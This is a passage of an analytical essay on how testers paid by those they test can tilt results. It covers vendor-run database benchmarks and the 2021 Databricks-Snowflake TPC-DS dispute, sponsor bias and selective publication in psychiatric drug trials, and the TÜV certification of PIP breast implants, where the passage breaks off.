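Makers' own claims had little credibility by the mid-1980s. Many used TP1, an IBM test that simulated withdrawals and deposits at cash machines. It left out the network and the waiting customers, which inflated the scores, and nobody supervised its use. In April 1985 the computer scientist Jim Gray and 24 others anonymously published a stricter test, DebitCredit. It required a system to complete 95% of transactions in under a second, and anyone using the test to publish the system's full cost. Vendors adopted the name but often dropped the requirements that slowed their systems. Kim Shanley of the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) gives this account in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998).

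On 10 August 1988 the industry analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to found the TPC. Each joined out of self-interest, believing that its competitors' inflated claims were ruining everyone's credibility. The council published its first test, TPC-A, in November 1989. The test's rules fixed the workload and required each company to state the price of the complete system and release all its test data in a "full disclosure report".

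Rivals read the disclosure reports and complained, but at first nobody could rule on the complaints, so in 1990 and 1991 the TPC gave a technical board the job of investigating them. The board makes a recommendation, all TPC members vote, and the TPC removes any result that significantly breaks the rules. In June 1991 the TPC added rules on advertising, after companies had begun to make claims that went well beyond their official results. It has since fined companies for major violations.

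In April 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, charged that Oracle had added an option called "discrete transactions" to its database solely to inflate its TPC-A scores. Standish argued that a typical customer would not use the option. Oracle replied that it had followed the written rules. Shanley concedes that Oracle had a point, because the rules required commercially available software and the option was part of a product that anyone could buy.

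The TPC never decided whether Oracle's option was a trick. Instead, in September 1993, it passed Clause 0.2, which prohibits any "benchmark special", meaning a feature whose main purpose is to raise TPC scores and which has no corresponding real-world use. When the clause took effect in TPC-A in June 1994, Oracle chose not to test its option against it, and by October it had withdrawn all its results. The withdrawal looks bad for Oracle but doesn't prove that the option was a benchmark special. The clause depends on a feature's purpose, which is hard to establish from outside, and a company might withdraw a defensible result to avoid the argument.

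The TPC also decided in late 1993 that a certified auditor must approve every result before its sponsor submits or advertises it. Until then, the council could act only after publication, when competitors had already suffered harm.

Even under these rules, scores rose faster than real performance. The best TPC-A result rose 111-fold in about four years, from 33 transactions a second to 3,692. Shanley, who had reason to defend the test, writes that products had not improved that much. The first runs were poorly optimised, and vendors learned from one another how best to run the test. But they also fixed real faults that the test had exposed.

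### The audited record of November 2021

On 2 November 2021 Databricks announced a record on TPC-DS, a TPC test that imitates the data analysis of a large retailer. Its 37-page disclosure report (Databricks 2021) describes a run on 100 terabytes of artificial sales data, using 257 machines rented from Amazon. Databricks staff loaded the data on 18 August and ran the timed queries early the next day. François Raab of InfoSizing audited the result.

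TPC-DS combines four measurements. The first is the time needed to load the data, here 7,929 seconds. Next comes the "power run", in which the system answers 99 queries one after another, which took 3,528 seconds. In the throughput test four streams of 99 queries run at once. The system did this twice, in 9,488 and 9,844 seconds, and after each round it had to add and delete records, which took 1,984 and 2,065 seconds. The score is

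database size × number of queries ÷ ⁴√(P × T × M × L).

The size is 100,000 gigabytes, and the number of queries is 396 (four times 99). P is 3.92 hours, which is four times the length of the power run. T is 5.37 hours, the total for the two throughput rounds. M is 1.12 hours, the total for the two rounds of changes, and L is 0.088 hours, which is 4% of the loading time. These figures give Databricks' official score of 32,941,245. Because of the fourth root, halving any one of the four times raises the score by only 19%, so a company cannot get a very high score by answering isolated queries quickly and neglecting the rest.

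According to the TPC's results list, the previous record holder, Alibaba, had scored 14,861,137, so Databricks was 2.2 times as fast. But Databricks' price per unit of performance was only 10% lower, $157.57 against $175.23, because its system cost about twice as much. Its total was $5,190,345 for three years, including three laptops at $279.99 each. TPC rules prohibit companies from lowering this figure with individually negotiated discounts.

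### The comparison outside the audit

On the same day, Databricks publicised a second result, from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. Researchers there had found Databricks 2.7 times faster than Snowflake in a direct comparison, according to Databricks' press release in Datanami's *Databricks Lakehouse Takes the Lead in New Data Warehousing Benchmarks* (2021). Blocks and Files' *Snowflake rebuts DataBricks' Snowflake performance comparison as lacking integrity* reports that Databricks was also 7.4 times cheaper at ordinary cloud prices and 12 times cheaper at "spot" prices, the reduced rates for spare machines that the cloud company can take back.

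The Barcelona team based its work on TPC-DS, but the TPC had not audited it, according to *Databricks TPC-DS benchmarks fuel analytics platform wars*. Databricks called the study "separate". The press reports did not say who had paid for it, so readers could not tell whether it was commissioned or independent. Databricks announced both results together, which made it easy to assume that the auditor had also checked the comparison with Snowflake.

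Carl Olofson, an analyst at the research firm IDC who had not yet seen the results, told SiliconANGLE (2021) that a vendor testing alone invariably sets up the test to favour its own product. He would trust a comparison only if one independent laboratory had tested all the products on the same configuration.

### Snowflake's counter-benchmark

Snowflake responded on 12 November with *Industry Benchmarks and Competing with Integrity* (2021), in which it complained that the published figures for its product were "not transparent, audited, or reproducible". It had run the 99 queries itself in 3,760 seconds, less than half the time Databricks had reported for it. At Snowflake's list price of $256 an hour, the run cost $267, against $1,791 in Databricks' comparison. Snowflake calculated that Databricks' audited power run would have cost $275, so the two products were about equally good value.

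| Figure | Source | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Databricks: score of 32,941,245; three-year price of $5,190,345 | Databricks' run | TPC-certified auditor |
| Databricks: power run of 3,528 seconds | Same run | TPC-certified auditor |
| Databricks 2.7 times faster than Snowflake; Snowflake run at $1,791 | Barcelona comparison | No TPC audit |
| Snowflake: 3,760 seconds, $267 | Snowflake's run | No audit, but customers could repeat it |
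| Snowflake, larger size: 2,597 seconds | Snowflake's run of a preview product | No audit |
| Databricks: $275 for the power run | Snowflake's calculation | No audit |

The two prices for Snowflake differ by a factor of 6.7. Speed accounts for a factor of slightly more than two, and the rest must come from the hourly price. Snowflake based its own figure on its Standard Edition and said the test didn't require the Enterprise Edition, which implies that the other price was based on Enterprise.

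The $275 for Databricks also depends on how a customer pays. Snowflake used hourly rental prices, while the auditor had checked a three-year price. Spread over three years of continuous use, the audited price is about $198 an hour, or $194 for the power run. The audited price suits a customer who keeps the system busy day and night, while Snowflake's figure is fairer to one who needs it for an hour.

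Snowflake made several testing choices that favored its own product, most of which it disclosed. It used the better of two successive runs, which it said improved the time by about 5%. It ran only the power run, so it reported no results for loading, simultaneous users or changes to the data. It also claimed a clear win over Databricks in total time by using a larger configuration that was still in preview, although it agreed in the same post that nobody should benchmark preview features. If that configuration costs twice as much per hour, the faster run would cost about $369. Snowflake conceded at the end of the post that its results were not comparable with published TPC results.

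### The argument over the data set

Databricks replied on 15 November with *Snowflake Claims Similar Price/Performance to Databricks, but Not So Fast!*, according to Rickard's *The Collision Course of Databricks and Snowflake*. Curated SQL's *Benchmarking Databricks vs Snowflake* quotes a passage in which Databricks staff wrote of "sour grapes" and stood by their results. They also objected to the data set Snowflake had used. The software company Acceldata reports that Databricks reran its test, confirmed the results and shared its method.

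Snowflake's own description partly supports the objection. The company invited anyone to open a trial account and repeat the test with four mouse clicks, in about an hour and for a few hundred dollars. But the script runs on a sample database that Snowflake had created and shared with every customer. In an official test, the company must generate the data with the TPC's program, time the loading and disclose how it arranged the tables. Databricks, for example, had divided four large tables by day. Such choices matter because a database with well-sorted records can skip most of them when it answers a query.

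A customer who repeated Snowflake's test could therefore confirm the time on Snowflake's copy of the data, but not how much work had gone into preparing that copy, or whether queries on the customer's own data would run as fast after ordinary loading. Snowflake may have done nothing special, but a reader could not tell. An audited Snowflake result would have largely settled the matter, but the TPC's list at this size has results only from Databricks and Alibaba.

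The audited figures for Databricks deserve more trust than anything else in the exchange. The evidence on Snowflake is two unaudited times that differ by a factor of two, one from a study whose funding is unclear and one from Snowflake. These times don't establish Databricks' 2.7-fold lead or Snowflake's claim of equal value. Unlike Microsoft and Red Hat in 1999, the companies never tuned their products side by side in a third party's laboratory.

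### New clauses and unpublished tests

The dispute changed both companies' terms. Olsson and Xin write that until that month, Databricks had a DeWitt clause like those of Oracle and Snowflake. Databricks removed it on 8 November, six days after publicising a comparison that named Snowflake, and added a "DeWitt Embrace Clause". Under this clause, a competitor that benchmarks Databricks can't enforce its own ban against Databricks, which can then test the competitor's product and name it. Amazon already had a similar term, which the database blog Small Datum (2020) quoted in January 2020. Snowflake announced in its post of 12 November that it had changed its Acceptable Use Policy to allow benchmarks that are fair, transparent and replicable.

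Reciprocal terms like these mostly help vendors in disputes with each other. Databricks may test Oracle if Oracle tests Databricks. But Oracle's clause still restricts a university researcher who wants to compare the two, even though Databricks now permits the test.

Vendors continued to publish results that nobody could check after the terms changed. In June 2022 Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, cited an unpublished TPC-DS test to claim a 30-fold advantage over Snowflake in price and performance (BigDATAwire, *Databricks Claims 30x Advantage in the Lakehouse, But Does It Hold Water?*, 2022). Snowflake had promised in 2021 not to publish synthetic industry benchmarks, but a more recent Snowflake comparison page advertises performance twice as fast as Databricks'. A new round had begun by June 2026. *Benchmarking low latency, high concurrency analytics engines* compares new Snowflake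 figures with a chart from a Databricks keynote and claims a lead of 1.4 to 3 times at the larger sizes. Snowflake's side could not replicate the chart's results for a competitor called only "Vendor 2" because Databricks had not disclosed the details.

Other companies, including SingleStore and PlanetScale, have dropped their bans. SingleStore did so in *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Greater Transparency in Benchmarking*. But Dicken of PlanetScale writes in *Transparency in benchmarking* that many cloud vendors still restrict comparative tests, and Luu lists Oracle among the companies that still forbid publication.

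### What an auditor cannot check

An audit under common rules removes many of the ways a sponsor could tilt a test. The sponsor cannot leave out the slow stages, hide a setting, quote a private discount or use a feature that exists only for the benchmark, unless it also deceives the auditor and every rival who reads the disclosure report.

They do not require anyone to take part. A company that does badly in rehearsal can choose not to submit a result, so the official list is also selective, though each entry is sound. TPC (2026) now lists only three results for the current version of TPC-DS, one from Tencent and two from Alibaba, all priced in Chinese currency. Neither Databricks nor Snowflake is on the list, and the TPC does not consider results from different major versions comparable. Snowflake argued in 2021 that the important database companies had largely stopped publishing results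 because the race for records produced special settings that did little for customers. That may be true, but the argument also suits Snowflake, which has no official result.

The larger gap is between the test's workload and the buyer's. In its own report, Databricks warns that it cannot guarantee that customers will see similar performance, or that comparisons "will necessarily be unbiased". The timings depend heavily on the mix of queries. In the report's power run, ten of the 99 queries took 43% of the time, and individual queries took between one and 246 seconds. For a company whose analysts mostly run quick queries, two databases could rank differently than they do by the official score.

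The TPC considers it misleading to compare results from databases of different sizes, so a record at 100 terabytes is of little use to a buyer who has one terabyte. The number of users also matters. The official test ran four streams of queries at a time, while Snowflake and Databricks argued mostly about a run with one stream, a limitation DeWitt had warned about in 1983.

A rival can exploit this gap by writing its own workload. Teradata, an older database company, ran 50 mixed queries for two hours. It reported in *Workload comparisons* that its product completed 197,366 queries, compared with 23,825 for Databricks and 3,144 for Snowflake. Teradata chose the mix of queries, though it may suit some buyers.

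Buyers can avoid this problem by testing the products on a sample of their own data and queries. Most DeWitt clauses allow that, because they restrict publication rather than testing. But the next buyer, who may have a very similar workload, has to pay to run the same test.

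## Drug trials paid for by the drug's maker

A company choosing a database can try the candidates on its own data, but a doctor choosing between two drugs can't learn much by trying them on a few dozen patients, because patients improve or relapse for many reasons. Doctors therefore depend on published trials, and industry pays for most of them. But rival companies have tested the same drugs against each other many times, so researchers can measure how far the results depend on who paid, which two reruns of computer tests could not show.

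### Each maker's drug beats its rival's

In the 1990s and early 2000s, several companies were selling second-generation antipsychotics, then new drugs for schizophrenia, and testing them against one another. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, collected 42 reports of such trials, 33 of which had company funding. In the abstracts of 30 sponsored trials, they replaced the drug names with "Drug A" and "Drug B" and removed the doses. Two physicians who did not know who had paid for the trials then judged which drug each abstract favoured.

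Of the 30 abstracts, 27 favoured the sponsor's drug. If each side had an even chance, a result this lopsided in the sponsors' favour would occur about four times in a million. The rating scale had no middle point, so an abstract that called the drugs about equal still had to count for one side, and some of the wins may have been small. The two physicians always agreed on which drug an abstract favoured, but much less often on how strongly.

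Researchers could sort twenty-one of the abstracts, each comparing two drugs, by which drug's maker had paid. Eighteen of these favoured the sponsor's drug. The conclusion about the same two drugs therefore tended to reverse when the other company paid, and the two conclusions could hardly both be right.

### Doses, patients, measures and reports

The dose of the rival drug matters in a trial, as the rival server's settings did in the Windows NT test. Studies in the mid-1990s found that risperidone, made by Janssen, worked best at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, and that higher doses caused more movement disorders without helping patients more. Janssen's own trials used 2 to 6 milligrams, while its competitors consistently used more, in some trials up to 12. *Discontinuation of treatment of schizophrenic patients is driven by poor symptom response* describes a 28-week trial that gave patients either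 10 to 20 milligrams of olanzapine, which Eli Lilly makes, or 4 to 12 of risperidone. The designers of later trials had the evidence on the best dose, though Heres and colleagues allow that those of the earliest trials presumably did not.

Trials gave patients too little of other drugs. They often capped olanzapine at 15 milligrams, which ruled out its most effective dose, 20. Patients on clozapine often averaged less than 400 milligrams a day, although doses of 600 or even 900 had worked in people whom other drugs had not helped. The low clozapine doses probably affected results. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies and found that clozapine at doses above 400 milligrams did better than risperidone.

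A trial's length can also favor one drug over another. Doctors have to start risperidone and clozapine at a low dose and raise it in steps, but they can start olanzapine at a full dose. In a trial of a few weeks, patients on olanzapine therefore spend more of the time at a full dose.

The choice of patients is harder for readers to check. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when several newer drugs were first compared with it, so some candidates for those trials had already taken it without success. Enrolling them would make risperidone look worse than it is. The researchers seldom reported whether they had excluded such patients.

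Some trials set out to show only that a drug was not much worse than its rival, so the result depends on how much worse the drug is allowed to be. Two of the trials accepted a drug as equivalent if it kept just over 60% of the rival's effect. If the rival lowered a patient's symptom score by 20 points, a drug that might lower it by only 12 or 13 could pass. A sponsor can also pick a measure on which its drug is sure to win, such as weight gain when doctors already know that the rival drug causes it.

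Heres and colleagues found that some write-ups described the sponsor's good results at length and put the bad ones in a short sentence at the end, or left them out. Patients often quit a long trial early, and an analyst can either use their last scores as their final ones or count only the patients who stayed. When the first method showed no significant difference between the drugs, a write-up could feature the results of the second. Companies also presented the same trial at several conferences under different first authors, which made one study look like several.

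Heres and colleagues considered most of these problems subtle and saw no general attempt to mislead. They also had no proof that any of the problems had changed a result, since that would require repeating the trial without the fault. They suggested asking the competitor for the right dose and schedule of its own drug, because the competitor knows that drug best. Microsoft and Mindcraft eventually did much the same by letting Red Hat tune Linux.

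### A public trial of the same drugs

The National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, paid for a trial called CATIE that compared four of the new drugs with perphenazine, an older one. Companies have little reason to pay for research on drugs whose patents have run out. The main measure was how long patients stayed on their assigned drug, whatever their reason for stopping, so both poor results and bad side effects counted against a drug.

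Most patients stopped within 18 months. MDedge's *Which antipsychotic do I choose next?* gives the shares:

| Drug | Patients who stopped taking it |
|---|---|
| Olanzapine | 64% |
| Risperidone | 74% |
| Perphenazine (older drug) | 75% |
| Ziprasidone | 79% |
| Quetiapine | 82% |

Lieberman, Stroup and McEvoy, who led the work, concluded that olanzapine was the most effective by this measure and that perphenazine did about as well as the other three. But olanzapine caused more weight gain and larger rises in blood sugar and blood fats.

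The pooled analysis of 78 studies supported Lilly's trials. It found olanzapine more effective than risperidone, quetiapine, ziprasidone and aripiprazole. When two makers each claim that their drug is better, one of them may well be right, but a doctor could not have told which from the sponsored abstracts. Doctors could not rely on those trials to learn about drawbacks either, because Heres and colleagues found that some reports lacked information on weight gain with olanzapine.

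MDedge's *CATIE's surprises* reports complaints that CATIE, though publicly funded, had also favoured olanzapine in its dosing. Patients on olanzapine typically took 20.1 milligrams a day, which is equivalent to about 160 milligrams of ziprasidone, but patients on ziprasidone typically took 112.8 milligrams, or 30% less. The dose of perphenazine was also low by older standards. So the trial's ranking of the new drugs is open to some of the same objections as the companies' rankings, although nobody running CATIE stood to gain from sales of the winner.

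### Sponsored and unsponsored trials across medicine

Antipsychotics could be an unusual case. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues published the broadest check, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. The review combined 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with other studies. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

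The review gives its results as risk ratios, where a ratio of 1 would mean that sponsored studies were favourable as often as the rest.

| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
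| Results and conclusions agree | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |

If 60 of every 100 unsponsored studies reported that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The figure for harms is too uncertain to show a difference either way. The last row shows that conclusions matched the results less often in sponsored studies, which suggests that some of the tilt toward sponsors' products comes from how authors sum up their results.

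The reviewers then looked for an explanation in the faults that medical researchers routinely check for, such as failing to assign patients at random, conceal the assignments, follow patients to the end or report the planned outcomes. Sponsored studies did no worse on any of these, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which drug. The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checks do not explain.

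The risk-of-bias checks mostly cover how researchers carried out a published study. They don't cover whether researchers gave the rival drug at a fair dose, or whether the company has other trials it left unpublished. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, told Medical Xpress (2017) that no standard tool counted industry sponsorship itself as a risk of bias.

But the review compared trials of different products, so part of the gap may still come from companies putting their money into better drugs.

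### The same two drugs under different sponsors

In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), the economist Tamar Oostrom compared trials that tested the same drugs against each other. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone paid for, and in one of the three trials with other funding.

She did this systematically for antidepressants and antipsychotics, using 509 published trials in which neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. For two treatments A and B, the calculation is

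sponsorship effect = (A − B when A's maker is involved) − (A − B when it is not).

In trials of the antidepressant paroxetine that involved its maker, 47% of patients on the drug improved substantially, compared with 31% on a placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%, a gap of 2 points. The difference between the two gaps, 14 points, is the sponsorship effect for paroxetine against placebo.

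Across all of Oostrom's comparisons, a drug did better when its maker was involved, by 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of spread, used here to compare results from different symptom scales). The average advantage of a drug over the weakest treatment in its trial was only 0.35, so the sponsorship effect was about half that size. A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the best in its trial. When Oostrom looked only at trials after a drug's approval, the effect was 15% smaller.

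Companies tested more effective drugs than governments and universities did, as critics of the earlier studies had suspected. Companies also compared their drugs with weaker alternatives. Both practices widen the gap in results between sponsored and unsponsored trials, so a figure like Cochrane's combines their effects with the one that Oostrom isolated.

Her result for antipsychotics alone was not statistically significant. Only about a quarter of the trials tested antipsychotics, so this doesn't contradict Heres and colleagues, but most of the support for her estimate comes from trials of antidepressants.

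### Missing trials or tilted ones

Oostrom's explanation differs from the one Heres and colleagues proposed. She compared sponsored and unsponsored trials on length, dose, size, and the patients' age, sex and initial illness, and found only small differences. Adjusting for all of them reduced the effect from 0.17 to 0.16. The effect was about as large among trials that used the same minimum dose.

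Publication made a bigger difference. Companies were much more likely to publish a trial if their drug had done well in it. For drugs without a sponsor, the link between good results and publication was weak. Adding Oostrom's data from 77 unpublished trials to the published ones cut the sponsorship effect by 20%.

There must be many more unpublished trials than these. Of 163 suitable antidepressant trials that companies and researchers had registered from 2006 to 2010, her data contained results for only 23%, so she assumed about four trials had taken place for every one she could see. If the missing ones resemble the 77, including them would remove about 90% of the effect. She got this figure by counting each unpublished trial 19 times, and calls it a back-of-the-envelope calculation with a large margin of error.

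By her best estimate, the design differences she measured explain 4% of the effect, but they could plausibly explain up to 45%. She could not measure subtler choices, such as whether a trial admitted patients whom the rival drug had already failed to help. Missing trials do seem to matter a great deal for antidepressants. For antipsychotics, the doses that Heres and colleagues listed are still the most promising explanation, but nobody has rerun those trials with better doses.

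### What the regulator's files contained

Researchers can sometimes count the missing trials directly. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance about every trial it plans to use in its application, including the trial's main measure and method of analysis. The company must later hand over the results and raw data, which the agency's statisticians reanalyse.

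For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants and searched the journals for each trial. They wrote to the companies about the trials they could not find.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with it | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
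|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read all 51 published articles would have found 48 positive trials, or 94%. The FDA judged 51% of the trials in its files positive. Of the 48 trials published as positive, the agency considered only 37 positive, or about 77%.

In the 11 articles that disagreed with the FDA, the drug had failed on the measure the company had named beforehand. Nine articles omitted this result, and the other two gave it less prominence than a more favorable one. This required no false numbers, and a reader with only the article could not have noticed the switch to a better result.

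The drugs' average advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. The published figure was 32% too high overall, and between 11% and 69% too high for individual drugs. The drugs still worked on average, but less well than doctors had reason to think. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had turned them down.

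### What registration changed

The committee that sets rules for leading medical journals tried to stop this in 2005. Its journals would publish a trial that began in July of that year or later only if researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The public entry lets readers see that a trial exists even if no article follows. If the entry names the main measure, readers can also check whether the researchers later changed it.

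In Oostrom's data, the sponsorship effect was significantly smaller after 2005 than before. It was also smaller in registered trials, though the evidence for that is weaker because only 12% of the trials in her sample were registered.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison of journals with FDA files for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The companies had run 30 trials. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Seven of the 15 negative trials (47%) appeared as negative, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the paper's count. The journals exaggerated the newer drugs' advantage by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10 for the older drugs. The newer drugs' true advantage was smaller, at 0.24, so the journals still exaggerated it by about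 a fifth.

The results behind the average differed sharply by drug. All five negative trials of the two drugs approved in 2013 were published as negative, compared with only two of the ten for the two drugs approved earlier. Five of the other eight were trials of vilazodone, whose makers published both of its positive trials and none of its negative ones. The two positive trials had registry numbers, but the paper lists none for the five negative trials, so a doctor searching the public registry would probably have missed them.

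Registration would be expected to produce this change, but it could have had other causes. In 2007 Congress required companies to report the results of many trials to the public registry, even if no journal published them. The newer trials were also about three times as large, and big trials may be harder to leave unpublished. Because only four drugs were involved, one or two careful companies could account for much of the improvement.

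Oostrom cites an estimate that fewer than half of the trials covered by the 2007 law met its requirements, and writes that the government had never fined anyone for noncompliance. Readers can see from the registry that a trial's results are missing, but they can't see what those results were.

The results that do reach the registry look fairly sound. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, in *Phacking in Clinical Trials and How Incentives Shape the Distribution of Results*, examined the main outcomes of later-stage drug trials there. If researchers often nudged disappointing results until they were just statistically significant, many results would cluster right at that threshold, but the economists found no such cluster. This somewhat supports the view that companies' worst habit is withholding results rather than altering them, though the check can't cover trials whose sponsors never reported.

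Outsiders can learn more from a regulator's files than from a trial's registration, because the regulator already has the complete results. For years, however, the files were hard to get. The reviews of eight of the 12 older antidepressants were not on the FDA's website, and Turner's team had to get paper copies from colleagues who had filed freedom-of-information requests. The files also don't cover every trial. A company must submit the trials it uses to get a drug approved or its label changed. It may run others afterwards to set its drug apart from competitors, as in many of the comparisons between antipsychotics, and it doesn't have to submit those in the same way.

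Highly cited recent trials still favour their sponsors about as often as the antipsychotic trials did. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (2023) found favourable results in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone (92%) and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding. Trials are often highly cited because a drug succeeded, so these figures don't measure bias. The full protocol (the detailed plan of the trial) was available for 359 of these 409 trials, but the data were available for only five.

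### How doctors respond to a funding statement

Journals now tell readers who paid for a trial. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim and colleagues, 2012) tested whether readers adjust for this information. Specialists in internal medicine rated abstracts about invented drugs, some describing rigorous trials and others weak ones. Each abstract named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health, or no source of funds, chosen at random.

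The doctors could tell rigorous trials from weak ones and were more willing to prescribe a drug after a rigorous trial. But when the funding statement named a company, they trusted the trial less and were less willing to prescribe the drug, even when the trial was rigorous. Because each doctor saw a randomly chosen funder, the statement must have caused the difference.

The Cochrane review partly justifies the doctors' discounting, though it may look like prejudice to mark down a well-designed trial because of who paid for it. If sponsored trials pass the usual checks of rigour as often as others and still favour the sponsor more, a rigorous design is not a reason to stop discounting. Oostrom's estimate would justify cutting a sponsored drug's published advantage by about half on average, but not ignoring it.

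Nobody knows whether doctors correctly discount maker-funded trials in practice. The experiment asked them about hypothetical drugs, and Oostrom notes that studies of real prescribing have not separated trials by who paid for them. She roughly estimates that, if doctors are not already discounting these trials, doing so properly would be associated with 8% to 18% fewer prescriptions for psychiatric drugs.

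### How disclosure can change the adviser

A funding statement may also affect the people who make it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, using jars of coins. Estimators guessed how much money was in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers, who could examine the jar closely, sent them a suggested figure. Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, and others earned more when the estimator guessed high. The experimenters told some of the estimators paired with this second group how their adviser was paid.

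Advisers who were paid for high guesses suggested higher figures. They suggested even higher figures when they knew that the estimator had been told about their incentive. These estimators discounted the advice, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than estimators who had not been told.

The researchers offer two explanations. An adviser may exaggerate because he expects the other person to discount his advice. He may also feel that exaggeration is fair once the other person has been warned. Either could plausibly apply to a company that designs a trial knowing that the article will name it as the funder. But unlike the coin-jar experiment, a drug trial is checked by ethics committees, regulators and journal reviewers, and the company has to consider its reputation for years afterwards. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that disclosure can only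 help, but it is weak evidence that disclosure has made drug trials worse.

### The case for using company trials anyway

Dismissing all company trials would discard most of the evidence on drugs. Oostrom cites an estimate that industry funds 70% of trials, and these are often the best run. Heres and colleagues criticised the sponsors but praised their central randomisation, careful data collection and regular audits. The nine antipsychotic trials without company funding had between nine and 113 patients per group. With nine patients per group, only an enormous difference between two drugs could be distinguished from chance, so a doctor may learn almost nothing from such a trial even if it is entirely honest. Heres and colleagues also doubted that governments would pay for all the studies that schizophrenia treatment needs.

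The FDA approves drugs largely on trials paid for by the drugs' makers, and the more modest figures that Turner and colleagues found in its files came from those same trials. The companies had to tell the agency in advance what they would measure and then give it the results of all those trials, while doctors had only what the journals printed. In Drug Discovery News, Oostrom recommends keeping the sponsors and making them publish all their results.

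A doctor can judge a sponsored trial better by looking beyond its funding statement. The trial registry may show whether the main measure changed and how many other trials of the drug have no results. A second trial paid for by a rival company also helps, because its bias should run in the opposite direction. If both trials find the same thing, the finding is unlikely to be due to either sponsor's influence.

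## Safety inspectors paid by the firms they inspect

A safety certificate usually comes from a single inspector, so there is usually no rival-funded test to compare it with, as there sometimes is for a drug trial. In many markets, the firm under inspection chooses and pays the inspector, who may lose the client by reporting bad news. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) find this arrangement in financial accounting, credit ratings, food safety and carbon trading. They knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed such auditors' incentives, so they tested such a reform on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

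An experiment was useful because a scandal rarely shows whether payment was to blame. In 2010 French inspectors found the wrong silicone in a French company's breast implants. The company had paid its certifier for more than 12 years, but had also hired it to do only a very limited job.

### The certifier's job at PIP

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a breast implant maker in the south of France, needed approval from a notified body before it could sell its implants with the European CE mark. A notified body is an organisation that a member state has authorised to check medical devices. PIP went to the German company TÜV Rheinland. A judgment by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), describes TÜV's work. TÜV had to assess PIP's quality system for designing, making and checking implants, and examine the design file of the silicone model. The file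 listed a gel from the American company Nusil as the filling. TÜV approved the quality system in October 1997 and renewed its approval three times. It approved the design in March 2004 and again in May 2009.

By TÜV's account, its auditors had to check that PIP followed its quality system, the factory's set of procedures, when it ordered, received, tested and stored raw materials. They did this by reading documents, questioning staff and following a few randomly chosen batches. Auditors can do all of this properly without finding out what is inside an implant. The commercial court in Toulon found that TÜV had never taken an implant from the production line for analysis and had told PIP's managers in advance when its auditors were coming. TÜV answered that the law required tests and surprise visits only if it had some sign of trouble.

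TÜV made 13 visits between October 1997 and January 2010 and never reported a breach of the rules, according to *Prothèses PIP*, an article in the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin.

### How PIP hid the gel, and what it left in the books

A criminal investigation found that PIP had started using a cheaper, unapproved gel in October 2002, the month of TÜV's first renewal. The fraud emerged only after the implants began rupturing unusually often. TÜV told the courts that the rupture rate had stayed near 0.04% from 2002 to 2007, about average for silicone implants, and had risen only at the end of 2009. On 16 and 17 March 2010 the French medicines agency inspected PIP and found that many implants contained a gel other than Nusil's. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later, and a court eventually convicted its managers of fraud. About 300,000 women in 65 countries may have had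 the implants, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants*.

TÜV argued that PIP had deceived it too, by showing its inspectors false documents. The French courts accepted much of this. PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel whenever they heard an audit was coming, and the company deleted its purchases of that gel from the computer records.

But PIP had not falsified its records of buying the approved gel. They showed that purchases fell steeply from 2002 and that PIP bought none in 2004, although it made about 20,000 silicone implants that year.

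### What the courts expected TÜV to notice

French judges disagreed for years about whether TÜV should have seen this. The Toulon court held TÜV and its French sister company responsible in 2013, as the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts. In July 2015 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision, finding that both companies had fulfilled their duties as certifiers. By then TÜV had already paid €5.8 million in provisional compensation, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*.

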